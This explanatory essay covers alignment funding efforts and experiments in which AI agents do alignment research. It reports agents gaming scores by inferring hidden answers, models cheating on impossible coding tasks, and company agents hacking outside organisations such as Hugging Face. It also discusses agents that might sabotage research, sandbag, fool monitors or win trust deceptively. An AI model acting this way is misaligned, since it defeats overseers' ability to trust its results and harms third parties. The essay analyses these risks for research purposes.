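In one thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, but the people watching the screen see nothing wrong. To find out what the AI knows, its developers could train an extra component, a "reporter", to read the AI's internal state and answer questions about the vault.

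The developers would have to train the reporter on cases where people already know the answer, but two different kinds of reporter would get all those cases right. An honest reporter translates what the AI knows, while the other kind predicts what a person watching the screen would believe and gives that answer. The two disagree only when the camera footage misleads people, and in those cases the developers have no correct answers to train on.

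ARC asked for a training method that would produce the honest reporter, and judged entries by looking for counterexamples. A method failed if someone could describe a plausible situation in which it would produce the wrong reporter. According to Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the organisers might post a counterexample when several people sent in similar ideas, and later entries had to overcome it and all earlier counterexamples. ARC admitted that its rules were not fully precise and awarded prizes at its own discretion. Still, judges could reject bad ideas without agreeing in advance on what a good one would look like.

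The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports $70,000 in prizes after judges considered 30 proposals from 25 people. By the end of the contest, the center had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. That is about $1,400 per proposal, much less than the cost of a month of most researchers' time.

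None of the proposals solved the problem. ARC paid for ideas that seemed promising or made people think, even when it could see how they would fail. It kept working on the problem and later described a different open question as central to its approach: how to make precise the habit of assuming that two quantities are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

One entrant's idea shows why the contest was hard to win. He suggested training many reporters and giving them strange inputs, on which honest and dishonest reporters should behave differently. Honest reporters would probably be rare, so he would look for the unusual ones. The objection was that a dishonest reporter can be altered in a huge number of ways, and training would be more likely to produce any of these variants than an honest reporter. An unusual reporter would therefore almost certainly be dishonest too. Training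 ten times as many reporters would cost more and produce ten times as many misleading candidates.

Larger prizes might not have helped much either. The *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, an earlier contest for alignment research in general, drew 40 entries in its first round, then 37, 12 and 10, even though the last round paid the most, at $20,000. The organisers blamed the contest's low prestige and how much of their own time it took. ARC's contest, which had a well-defined question and a respected team of judges, attracted far more entries.

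A contest that lasts about two months mostly tests ideas that people can develop in that time. It provides little evidence about problems that require someone to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. It can still help a funder find people. Jacob Hilton, who won one of the early prizes alone and shared another, later joined ARC's staff. A prize fund of $274,000 is a cheap way to search if it uncovers even one or two people who can do this work well.

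### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI, one of the world's best-funded AI companies, set itself the goal of solving the alignment problem within four years, though it said success was not guaranteed. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and promised the effort a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The company planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use a vast number of copies to work out how to align more capable systems.

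OpenAI also said that to succeed, it had to produce evidence and arguments that convinced both machine-learning researchers and people who work on safety. It thought this was possible because many ideas had worked in early experiments and researchers could study much of the problem with existing models. Like Aschenbrenner, who joined the team and contributed to the announcement, the company saw alignment as a machine-learning problem and wanted to hire excellent machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment.

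The promise was vague about when the computing power would arrive. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, "20% over four years" could mean 20 units a year, 5 units a year, or 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. After ten months, the team would have received about 17 units on the first reading, about 4 on the second, and fewer than 1 on the third. OpenAI had also said that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted computing power that other groups used toward the 20%.

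In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded their team of about 25 people and moved the remaining members to other jobs. Leike wrote that his group had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*). They said the team got a much smaller share in the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more.

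These anonymous sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In theory, the company could have waited until the fourth year to keep its promise, but it disbanded the team before the end of the first year.

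In December 2023 the team published an experiment on whether a weak supervisor can control a stronger system, as people may one day have to. The researchers trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on a set of tasks, then used its answers, including the mistakes, to train the much stronger GPT-4. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model. When the researchers also trained it to favor its own confident answers, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

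The team measured success by how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and GPT-4's full ability the method closed. In a hypothetical example, a weak model gets 60% of answers right, and a strong model trained on correct answers gets 90%. If the strong model gets 75% when trained on the weak model's answers, it has closed half the gap. The method did not recover GPT-4's full ability, and it worked much less well for learning which answers people prefer. A small model's mistakes may also differ from those people would make when judging a system more capable than themselves. Still, within five months the team had found a way to study a future problem with existing models.

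One of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. If so, this is the clearest of these cases in which more resources would have produced more research. But no outside donor could have supplied the computing power at the time, because the team worked inside a company and with its private models. The obstacle was how OpenAI's leaders chose to allocate computers the company already had.

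Even the full 20% might not have led to a solution. The team lasted about 10 of its planned 48 months, too short a time to show much about whether its research would have worked. Altman and Greg Brockman said afterwards that the company would rely more on testing new models than on theories about how to make future ones safe. Such testing makes it easier to find faults in the next product, but it is less clear how it would produce a method people could trust before they build a system they cannot check.

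### Can money attract the best mathematicians?

Yudkowsky's doubts about paying geniuses to change fields come partly from experience. In a 2022 online discussion, someone suggested hiring Terence Tao, often described as the greatest living mathematician. Yudkowsky replied that he would gladly pay Tao if Tao wanted to do the work. But he said every adviser he had asked about such ideas had told him that nobody can pay people of that ability to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that attempts to pay university professors had not worked particularly well either.

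Others in the discussion were not convinced. One pointed out that John von Neumann, perhaps the most gifted mathematician of the 20th century, took contract work for extraordinary sums, and asked whether anyone had made Tao an offer or just assumed he would refuse. Another noted that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had told Tao that AI safety was more pressing than the problems he was working on. Because that was a conversation rather than a job offer, the claim remained largely untested at Tao's level.

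Jacob Tsimerman's move into AI safety in 2026 is the best test so far. Tsimerman, a professor at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal in July for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture. Days later he announced that he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety (BetaKit, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*). By September he was also setting up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with $10 million from Coefficient Giving.

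The order of events suggests that he was concerned about AI safety before anybody paid him. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper on ways AI might kill most or all of humanity. He told the Toronto Star that AI safety was the most important question of our time, and that he could best work on it inside an AI company. The grant for the institute came later, so it can't have created his interest. OpenAI may well have paid him far more than a university could, but given his earlier paper, pay is unlikely to have been his main reason for going there.

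AI's progress in mathematics may also have influenced Tsimerman. In May 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had made an important finding in geometry, on a problem he had tried to solve. He called it "a really impressive piece of work" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). A mathematician who expects machines to take over part of the subject gives up less by leaving it. Astral Codex Ten advertised the institute to mathematicians who were wondering what would be left for them to do, and did not mention pay.

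Tsimerman's case therefore doesn't refute what Yudkowsky's advisers said, because the subject already interested him. Their advice still allows that money could help recruit mathematicians who already care about AI safety, even if it can't make others care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 1,000 leading mathematicians care enough to work on it, and that half of them would do so if somebody covered their salary and made it easy to take leave. That offer would recruit ten people. If new results from AI companies raised the number who cared to 100, the same offer would recruit 50.

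The new institute will make such an offer. Hemmadi reports that it plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with engineers and researchers who build advanced models. It wants them to develop precise, reusable methods for measuring the risks of AI. It hopes to have 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30 to 100 that September. The first $10 million comes to about $333,000 each for 30 people but only $100,000 each for 100, so the institute will probably need more money if it recruits as many as it hopes.

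A semester is long enough for a mathematician to find out whether alignment is interesting, but probably too short to solve any of its central problems. The institute is better judged by how many of its visitors still work on alignment a year or two later, and whether they work on questions that matter. Choosing those questions may be the harder part, because great mathematicians are unusually good at proving precise statements, and much of the difficulty in alignment is deciding what to prove.

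### The UK's sixty small bets

Another way to search for ideas is to ask people in many subjects at once, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with the Alignment Project. It launched the project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. In February 2026 new partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, raised the total to £27 million. The institute chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

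If the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, each would get £450,000 on average. Business Today reports that individual grants would usually be between £50,000 and £1 million. Such sums can pay for a small team and some computing power for a year or two, but not for a large laboratory.

The funded approaches differ widely. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little capacity as possible to pursue its own goals. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives affect AI systems. Developers can make an AI forget things, which employers cannot do with employees, and this may offer new ways to shape its behaviour.

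Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are working on the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Current procedures can produce capable models, but researchers struggle to predict which of many possible solutions a model will end up with. The team's procedure follows a known probability distribution, so its results may be easier to predict. They will test it at a larger scale and try to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions towards more complicated, aligned ones. Even if the procedure works, somebody will still have to tell the aligned solutions from the misaligned ones.

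The project's selection process gives a rough idea of what more money might have bought. The institute asked 101 of the roughly 800 applicants for full proposals and funded 60 of them. Funding the other 41 at the average grant size would have cost about £18 million more. Some of those may have failed expert review rather than just missing the cut. But OpenAI said that its £5.6 million grant would let the project support more of the proposals that had passed review. That is enough for about 12 grants of average size.

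Reviewers scored the first applications partly on feasibility and on how directly people could act on the results. Those are sensible standards for spending public money, but they could work against someone with an important but half-formed idea. Benson-Tilsen warned that funders tend to put such people at a disadvantage. The institute reduced this danger by helping shortlisted applicants explain how their research might lead to safer AI, but applicants first had to explain their ideas clearly enough to be shortlisted.

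In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI said it wanted to fund outside research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working, because future breakthroughs in AI might change the alignment problem. People who think alignment is short of ideas would accept that reason. OpenAI also said that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe, and that it would have no influence over which projects the institute chose.

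It is too early to judge the grants, since the institute announced them only in February 2026 and academic projects often take years. The institute had planned to open another round in the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely that year, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A funder that wants professors to change direction needs to offer money for long enough that they can plan around it.

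### Resolution's $160 million

Some of the people behind the Alignment Project have since started a much more concentrated effort. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, founded Resolution in June 2026 with colleagues from his alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. It launched as Sequent, which *PSA* named as one of the few organisations that might be working directly on aligning superintelligence. A month after the launch, it announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported.

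The $160 million grant is about 22 times what MIRI spent in 2020, and slightly more than the $100 million to $150 million that Resolution's founders first set out to raise. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it took six weeks to get from the first conversation to a confirmed grant. Only $108 million is certain. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs, so the funder will not have to pay for a large team if Resolution cannot hire one.

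Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants reasons to expect it to be safe. Its founders think AI companies mostly fix faults after finding them. Such fixes may work, but they give little idea of when they will stop working. The founders plan to pursue several lines of theory and experiment. All of them could fail, but if any succeeded, it might give people much more confidence.

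Some researchers are looking for proofs about training methods such as debate. Ideally, a proof would show that enough training brings the chance of unsafe behaviour below any chosen level. Suppose someone proved that after n training examples the chance was at most 1/√n. A developer would need a million examples to guarantee a chance of at most one in a thousand, and a trillion to guarantee one in a million. A correct proof can still be useless in practice if it requires more training than is feasible.

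The founders know of such proofs for some simpler learning methods but not for neural networks, and they don't expect to find one. Instead, they plan to make assumptions about how training behaves, prove what would follow, and use experiments to bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. The safety of the resulting systems would depend on how well the proven results hold when the assumptions are only roughly true.

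Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to study how networks develop during training and when developers can most easily influence them. Its founders say that this might identify what developers can adjust without showing how to adjust it. Debate might help developers choose the adjustments, because it gives people a way to judge answers that they could not check alone. Learning theory might in turn show whether training can produce honest debaters, which matters because a proof that honesty is the best strategy in a debate is of little use if training never produces debaters that follow it.

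The main argument for spending so much on one organisation is that people who share a building can exchange ideas every day. If separate groups do so every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have about six chances to learn from one another. Resolution's research directors will have a lot of freedom within their own areas, which may help preserve different approaches. But they will all report to Irving and initially depend on a single funder, so one person's mistaken judgement could affect all of their work.

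Resolution's plans also show the limits of a large budget. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and its founders say a shortage of experienced researchers makes it hard to spend money on new organisations. They admit they may make the shortage worse by hiring people others also need, and they do not plan to train beginners who need a lot of supervision. Some of the grant will therefore pay people who would have worked on alignment anyway, though they may get more done with better equipment and more colleagues.

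Resolution's founders write that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies train their largest models. Resolution hopes that its size, and AI systems that help with mathematics and programming, will allow it to do so. So far it has published plans. It would also count clear evidence of why alignment is hard as a useful result.

### What the richest developers do not show

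AI companies have far larger budgets than any of these programmes, but outsiders know much less about how they spend them. OpenAI says it invests heavily in alignment and safety research, though the only sum in its announcement about the Alignment Project is the $7.5 million it gave away. Anthropic's figure for one week, about 6% of its research computing, is more informative. It still does not show what the researchers used the computing for or what they had to leave undone.

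Even an honest total of alignment spending would depend on what the company counted. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research, including $10 million on alignment methods for future systems and $90 million on training its current models to follow instructions. It could defensibly say that alignment gets either 1% or 10% of the budget, because following instructions makes a model safer in some ways and also easier to sell.

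OpenAI announced a percentage of computing power for the Superalignment team, but it did not publish the information outsiders would need: how much the team received, how much it had asked for, and which requests managers refused. People learned about the dispute because former staff and others took the risk of talking to a journalist. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign agreements under which OpenAI could take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said the company had never enforced this rule and was removing it.

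In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents they were running internally had hacked outside organisations without being explicitly told to, according to BetaKit. In one case, a group of OpenAI agents spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood Research's chief scientist helped with an independent investigation of the attack. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million over two years to help Redwood grow.

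These incidents show that the companies' safety work was not good enough for those agents, however much it cost. They don't show whether the companies spent too little, spent badly, or lacked a method that would have worked. The developer with the most incidents may still have the best safety team, just as the bank with the most hacking incidents may have the best security team.

A company can also use its position to give alignment researchers more time, which no donor can do directly. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed to "pace the frontier" of AI, as Astral Codex Ten put it. Some employees have since begun to organise to hold their employers to the promise. If the companies slow down, Resolution and the 60 teams in the Alignment Project will have longer to produce something useful, which could help them more than another grant.

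### What ran out first

| Attempt | Money | Outcome so far | What seems to have run short |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 programme | over $7.4 million in 2020, for the whole institute | its leaders gave up on it | a promising approach, and time |
| ARC's prize | $274,000 | 197 proposals, none a solution | ideas that survived a counterexample |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | a share of computing power that OpenAI never defined | one new kind of experiment before the team closed | computing power that the company had but did not provide |
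| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | $10 million at first | recruiting | too early to tell |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | 60 projects under way | too early to tell |
| Resolution | $160 million, partly conditional | plans and hiring | too early to tell, but experienced staff are scarce |

None of the three finished attempts ended because donors refused to pay. This is only weak evidence that alignment has enough money, because the list includes only programmes that somebody funded, as all six were. A project that nobody would fund may never have started, and would leave no record of its failure. The 41 shortlisted proposals that the Alignment Project did not fund are better evidence on whether money is short than anything that happened at MIRI.

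The finished cases are more useful for judging what kind of funding helps. Another $1 million would probably have changed little at MIRI in 2020, when its leaders no longer believed in their main project. Doubling ARC's prizes would not have eliminated the counterexamples. Both might have gained more from long-term support for people with very different ideas, though neither case proves that such people existed. The Superalignment team had ideas to test and people to test them, so it probably could have used more computing power well.

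Its fate also helps explain why a donor might prefer an independent organisation. An AI company can't divert Resolution's computing budget to a product team. But Resolution expects to need the most capable models, which belong to the companies. Its founders worry that developers may refuse to share them with outsiders, or may not be free to decide. They plan to spend part of their money on security good enough to earn access, but a company could still refuse.

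## Experiments that put AI agents in the researcher's place

OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to hand alignment research to many copies of an AI system, but the company disbanded the team in 2024. Other researchers have since tried this approach. If AI agents can do the work well, a funder can buy research labour almost as easily as computing power, without waiting years for people to train. In the earlier model of complementary inputs, extra money could never double output while the number of research leads stayed fixed. That limit would disappear if money could buy a substitute for the leads.

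Agents are cheap. In one Anthropic experiment, they cost about $4 an hour, excluding the chips they used to train other models, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. The value of an hour of an agent's work depends on the kind of research.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. They gave agents the problem the Superalignment team had studied in 2023, in which a weak model has to train a stronger one. They also kept that study's measure of success, which is how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability a method closes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

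Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then worked for five days and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, including model training. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. At $150 an hour, that would have cost $16,800, so the agents did much better on a similar budget.

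The gains only partly carried over to new settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's real training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They had tested only one idea and suspected they had set it up badly. They also warned that agents tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they work with.

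The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model choose it, which made the teacher unnecessary. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues disqualified these results, but they had not predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

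### Ten known failures

In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton described in *A3* an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported a much larger test in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten faults in small, publicly available models.

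| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | obeys a harmful request disguised to get past its safety training |
| Prompt injection | follows instructions hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | says something it privately knows is false when under pressure |
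| Hallucination | makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a way of retraining the model, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the result. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

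share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

The researchers used three to five tests for each failure and took the geometric mean of the results, which rewarded agents for improving on every test. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. The researchers rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

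The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, and generalised better than the methods from April. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. One likely reason is that the agents had to improve the model's results on several tests at once. When Chen and colleagues let them work on only one test, the gains did not generalise.

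### Twenty-eight people with one attempt each

For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six people's proposals closed an average of 20%. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents' result, though Anthropic says the agents' best method still performed 20% better.

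Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because people could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal, which the researchers then tested as written. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check on general abilities. Someone who had seen that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

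The agents also had about 150 attempts at each failure, and picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose each of 150 methods actually closes 50% of the gap, and each measurement is typically off by five points. The best method will appear to close about 63%. Tests on fresh data reduce this problem, and the agents' methods did well on them. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have beaten their volunteers.

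Even so, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 plus computing time, while eight hours of a person's time cost $1,200. A funder who wants to reduce a known, measurable fault can now buy a whole search by agents for about the price of one untested proposal from a person.

The researchers then asked whether a weaker model could help align a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same score the researchers used to judge it, and the score covered only the ten failures. Nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

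A later version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The new title fits better, because people had already identified these failures, built the tests and published methods that the agents could improve. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals used the same approach from the literature.

### Research questions without a score

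Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research with no score to improve. They asked agents to write their own papers on the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who wrote the originals to review the results. One question was about the personalities language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a certain kind of model is suited to.

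Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the AI model, and separate money for chips. The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1.

The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents did poorly once those ideas ran into difficulty. One agent planned to spend about 40 hours exploring but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting the change in data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work. When AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious weaknesses in the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

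More money would probably not have saved these projects, because both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its whole budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

The experiment covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the project's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this as a possible bias. They also published the reviews and many of the records so that others could check their judgement.

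The results can still be compared with those of Anthropic's August experiment, because the main agents in both ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The model could beat experienced researchers' untested ideas when a program scored every attempt. Without such a score, it could not tell when to abandon a weak project. The two experiments also used different software around the model, but the missing score seems more likely to explain most of the difference.

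### Measuring research taste

Researchers have begun to test parts of research taste, which usually sounds like something only experts can recognise in one another. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) examines one part by asking a model to predict which of two research ideas will do better on a set of tests. People can check the prediction by building both.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently a researcher uses experiments. The model under test chooses experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same for everyone, writes the code. If a human expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain result and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. On the seven of eight tasks that it agreed to attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 compared with the best human attempt at each. The plausible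 range for that multiplier is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead could be small. Its runs cost, on average, about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

Leading models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw may not last long. But the quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave every researcher a fixed problem and chose tasks with clear scores and quick feedback, so their results provide little evidence about whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

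In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven new papers and asked them to propose cheap follow-up experiments, predict the results and rank their proposals. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments. AI judges considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models' top-ranked proposals were better than random picks, but there was no evidence that they were better than the proposals the models had written down first.

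The models' ideas also tended to be similar. For one paper, each of the four larger models worked once alone and once as a team, and all eight runs began with the same experiment. A funder who pays for eight AI teams may therefore get much less variety than from eight human teams. The judges were also AI models, so their standards for what is valuable may have matched the agents'.

Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents may not need much taste if they can try enough ideas. The agents' starting points matter to some extent. In April, agents that were each given a different vague direction did much better than agents that all started with the same instructions. But in August, 30 runs that began with a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own.

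Having an agent try many ideas works only when each one can be checked quickly and at low cost. Suppose one in 100 of an agent's ideas is good. A batch of 300 then has a 95% chance of including at least one good idea. If a program can score each idea in half an hour, finding a good one is easy. But if a senior researcher paid $1,200 a day has to spend a day on each, checking them all costs $360,000 and takes more than a year of that person's time.

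For now, people can often check an agent's idea faster than they could have developed one. Wen and colleagues say that verifying their agents' solutions takes them far less time than proposing their own would have. Suppose a research lead needs ten days to develop an idea but only one to check an agent's. If one in five of the agent's ideas is as good as the lead's own, ten days of checking yields two good ideas on average instead of one. If only one in 20 is that good, finding one takes 20 days on average, and the lead would do better working alone.

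Wen and colleagues expect designing the tests to become the main bottleneck. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents creating new benchmarks and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents are not good enough at locating cheating within a piece of research. Even with automation, alignment may therefore still be short of experienced people, although each of them could get more done.

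### When experts disagree about the answer

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks from "fuzzy" ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has an answer that people can check and experts agree on. Reasonable experts may disagree on a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a result implies about future systems. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when people often get them wrong without realising it.

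Alignment research has more of these tasks than research into making AI more capable. A company can give a new model programming problems to find out whether it writes better code, but it can't safely give a very powerful model the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it would. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as weaker models and staged situations, and then judge how well the results predict what a very powerful model would do in a real situation.

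The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), similarly divides research into three kinds, and alignment includes all of them. In the first, anyone can judge a result by checking whether a number went up. The second is ordinary science, where experts must interpret results, but experiments and mathematics gradually settle their disagreements. The third is conceptual work, such as philosophy, where people mostly have to think about the question and have a much poorer record of reaching agreement.

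Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic about automating alignment research because he thinks people only need to build AI systems that can safely do it as well as the best human experts. Building those should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and may be much easier. The systems could then do decades of work quickly.

Carlsmith's plan starts with research that experiments can check, which agents would use to develop better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, people could train a model on easy physics problems and test whether it gives honest, correct answers to harder ones that people can still check. If it does, they have some reason to trust its answers to problems that are too hard for them to check. Tools that reveal a model's goals would help too. Carlsmith also expects companies to work on judging difficult research because they want to automate fields such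 as biology.

The plan can fail in several ways:

- An agent may flatter its judges, cheat on the test, or produce work that nobody knows how to evaluate.
- An agent with goals of its own may sabotage the research or deliberately hold back its best ideas. It may also behave well on the checkable problems in order to win people's trust.
- There may be too few examples of good alignment research to train on, or too little computing power, staff or time.

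Money could help directly with parts of the last problem. It could also pay for work on the other two, but that work might not succeed. Cheating is already common on some tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. In Anthropic's August experiment, a monitor found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), none of which produced a reported result. The monitor relied partly on the agents' reasoning, in which they often described what they were doing. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might manipulate the evaluation.

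Bowkis and colleagues worry about failure even if every agent is honest. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If there is a 3% chance that they share a blind spot that makes them all wrong, the chance is at least 3%, or 3,000 times as high. Paying for 500 more studies by the same agents would not remove the blind spot.

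Robustness researchers published defences for years before better tests showed that many did not work, but the delay had no serious consequences. An AI company that trusts a mistaken safety assessment may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. The extra studies behind that assessment would then have done harm by making the company more confident.

### The same agents can make AI more capable

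A company that can run thousands of automated researchers will use many of them to build stronger models. That work takes most of the same skills as alignment research, and a program that raises a safety score could raise a coding score if someone changed the test. Safety therefore depends on how much automation speeds up alignment research compared with the research that creates the danger.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment and the first dangerous system each need six more years of work at the present pace. Agents make checkable work ten times faster but don't speed up the rest. If 90% of capability research is checkable, the dangerous system arrives in about 1.1 years. If only half of alignment research is checkable, it takes 3.3 years. Alignment research then finishes more than two years after the dangerous system arrives, even though agents have nearly doubled its speed.

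The real shares are unknown, and capability research also needs judgement. Kanke cites a METR assessment that found no evidence of four leading AI companies relying on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. But Chen and colleagues have a similar concern about their own method. They could test 150 ideas in about 75 hours of chip time because each test took half an hour on one chip. Some serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each test took three days on one chip, the same search would need 10,800 hours.

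Faster capability research would also leave less time for the parts of alignment that agents can't speed up. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measure of taste into a forecasting model called the AI Futures Model, its middle estimate for the arrival of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that the recent trend continues and that their eight tasks resemble research at leading companies.

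Automated alignment research can still be a good investment. Companies have strong commercial reasons to automate capability research whatever alignment funders do, and Carlsmith thinks the most frightening outcome is one in which only capability research speeds up. He therefore also wants companies to be able to slow down. In the invented example, a delay of just over two years would let alignment catch up, which is much less time than alignment would need without automation.

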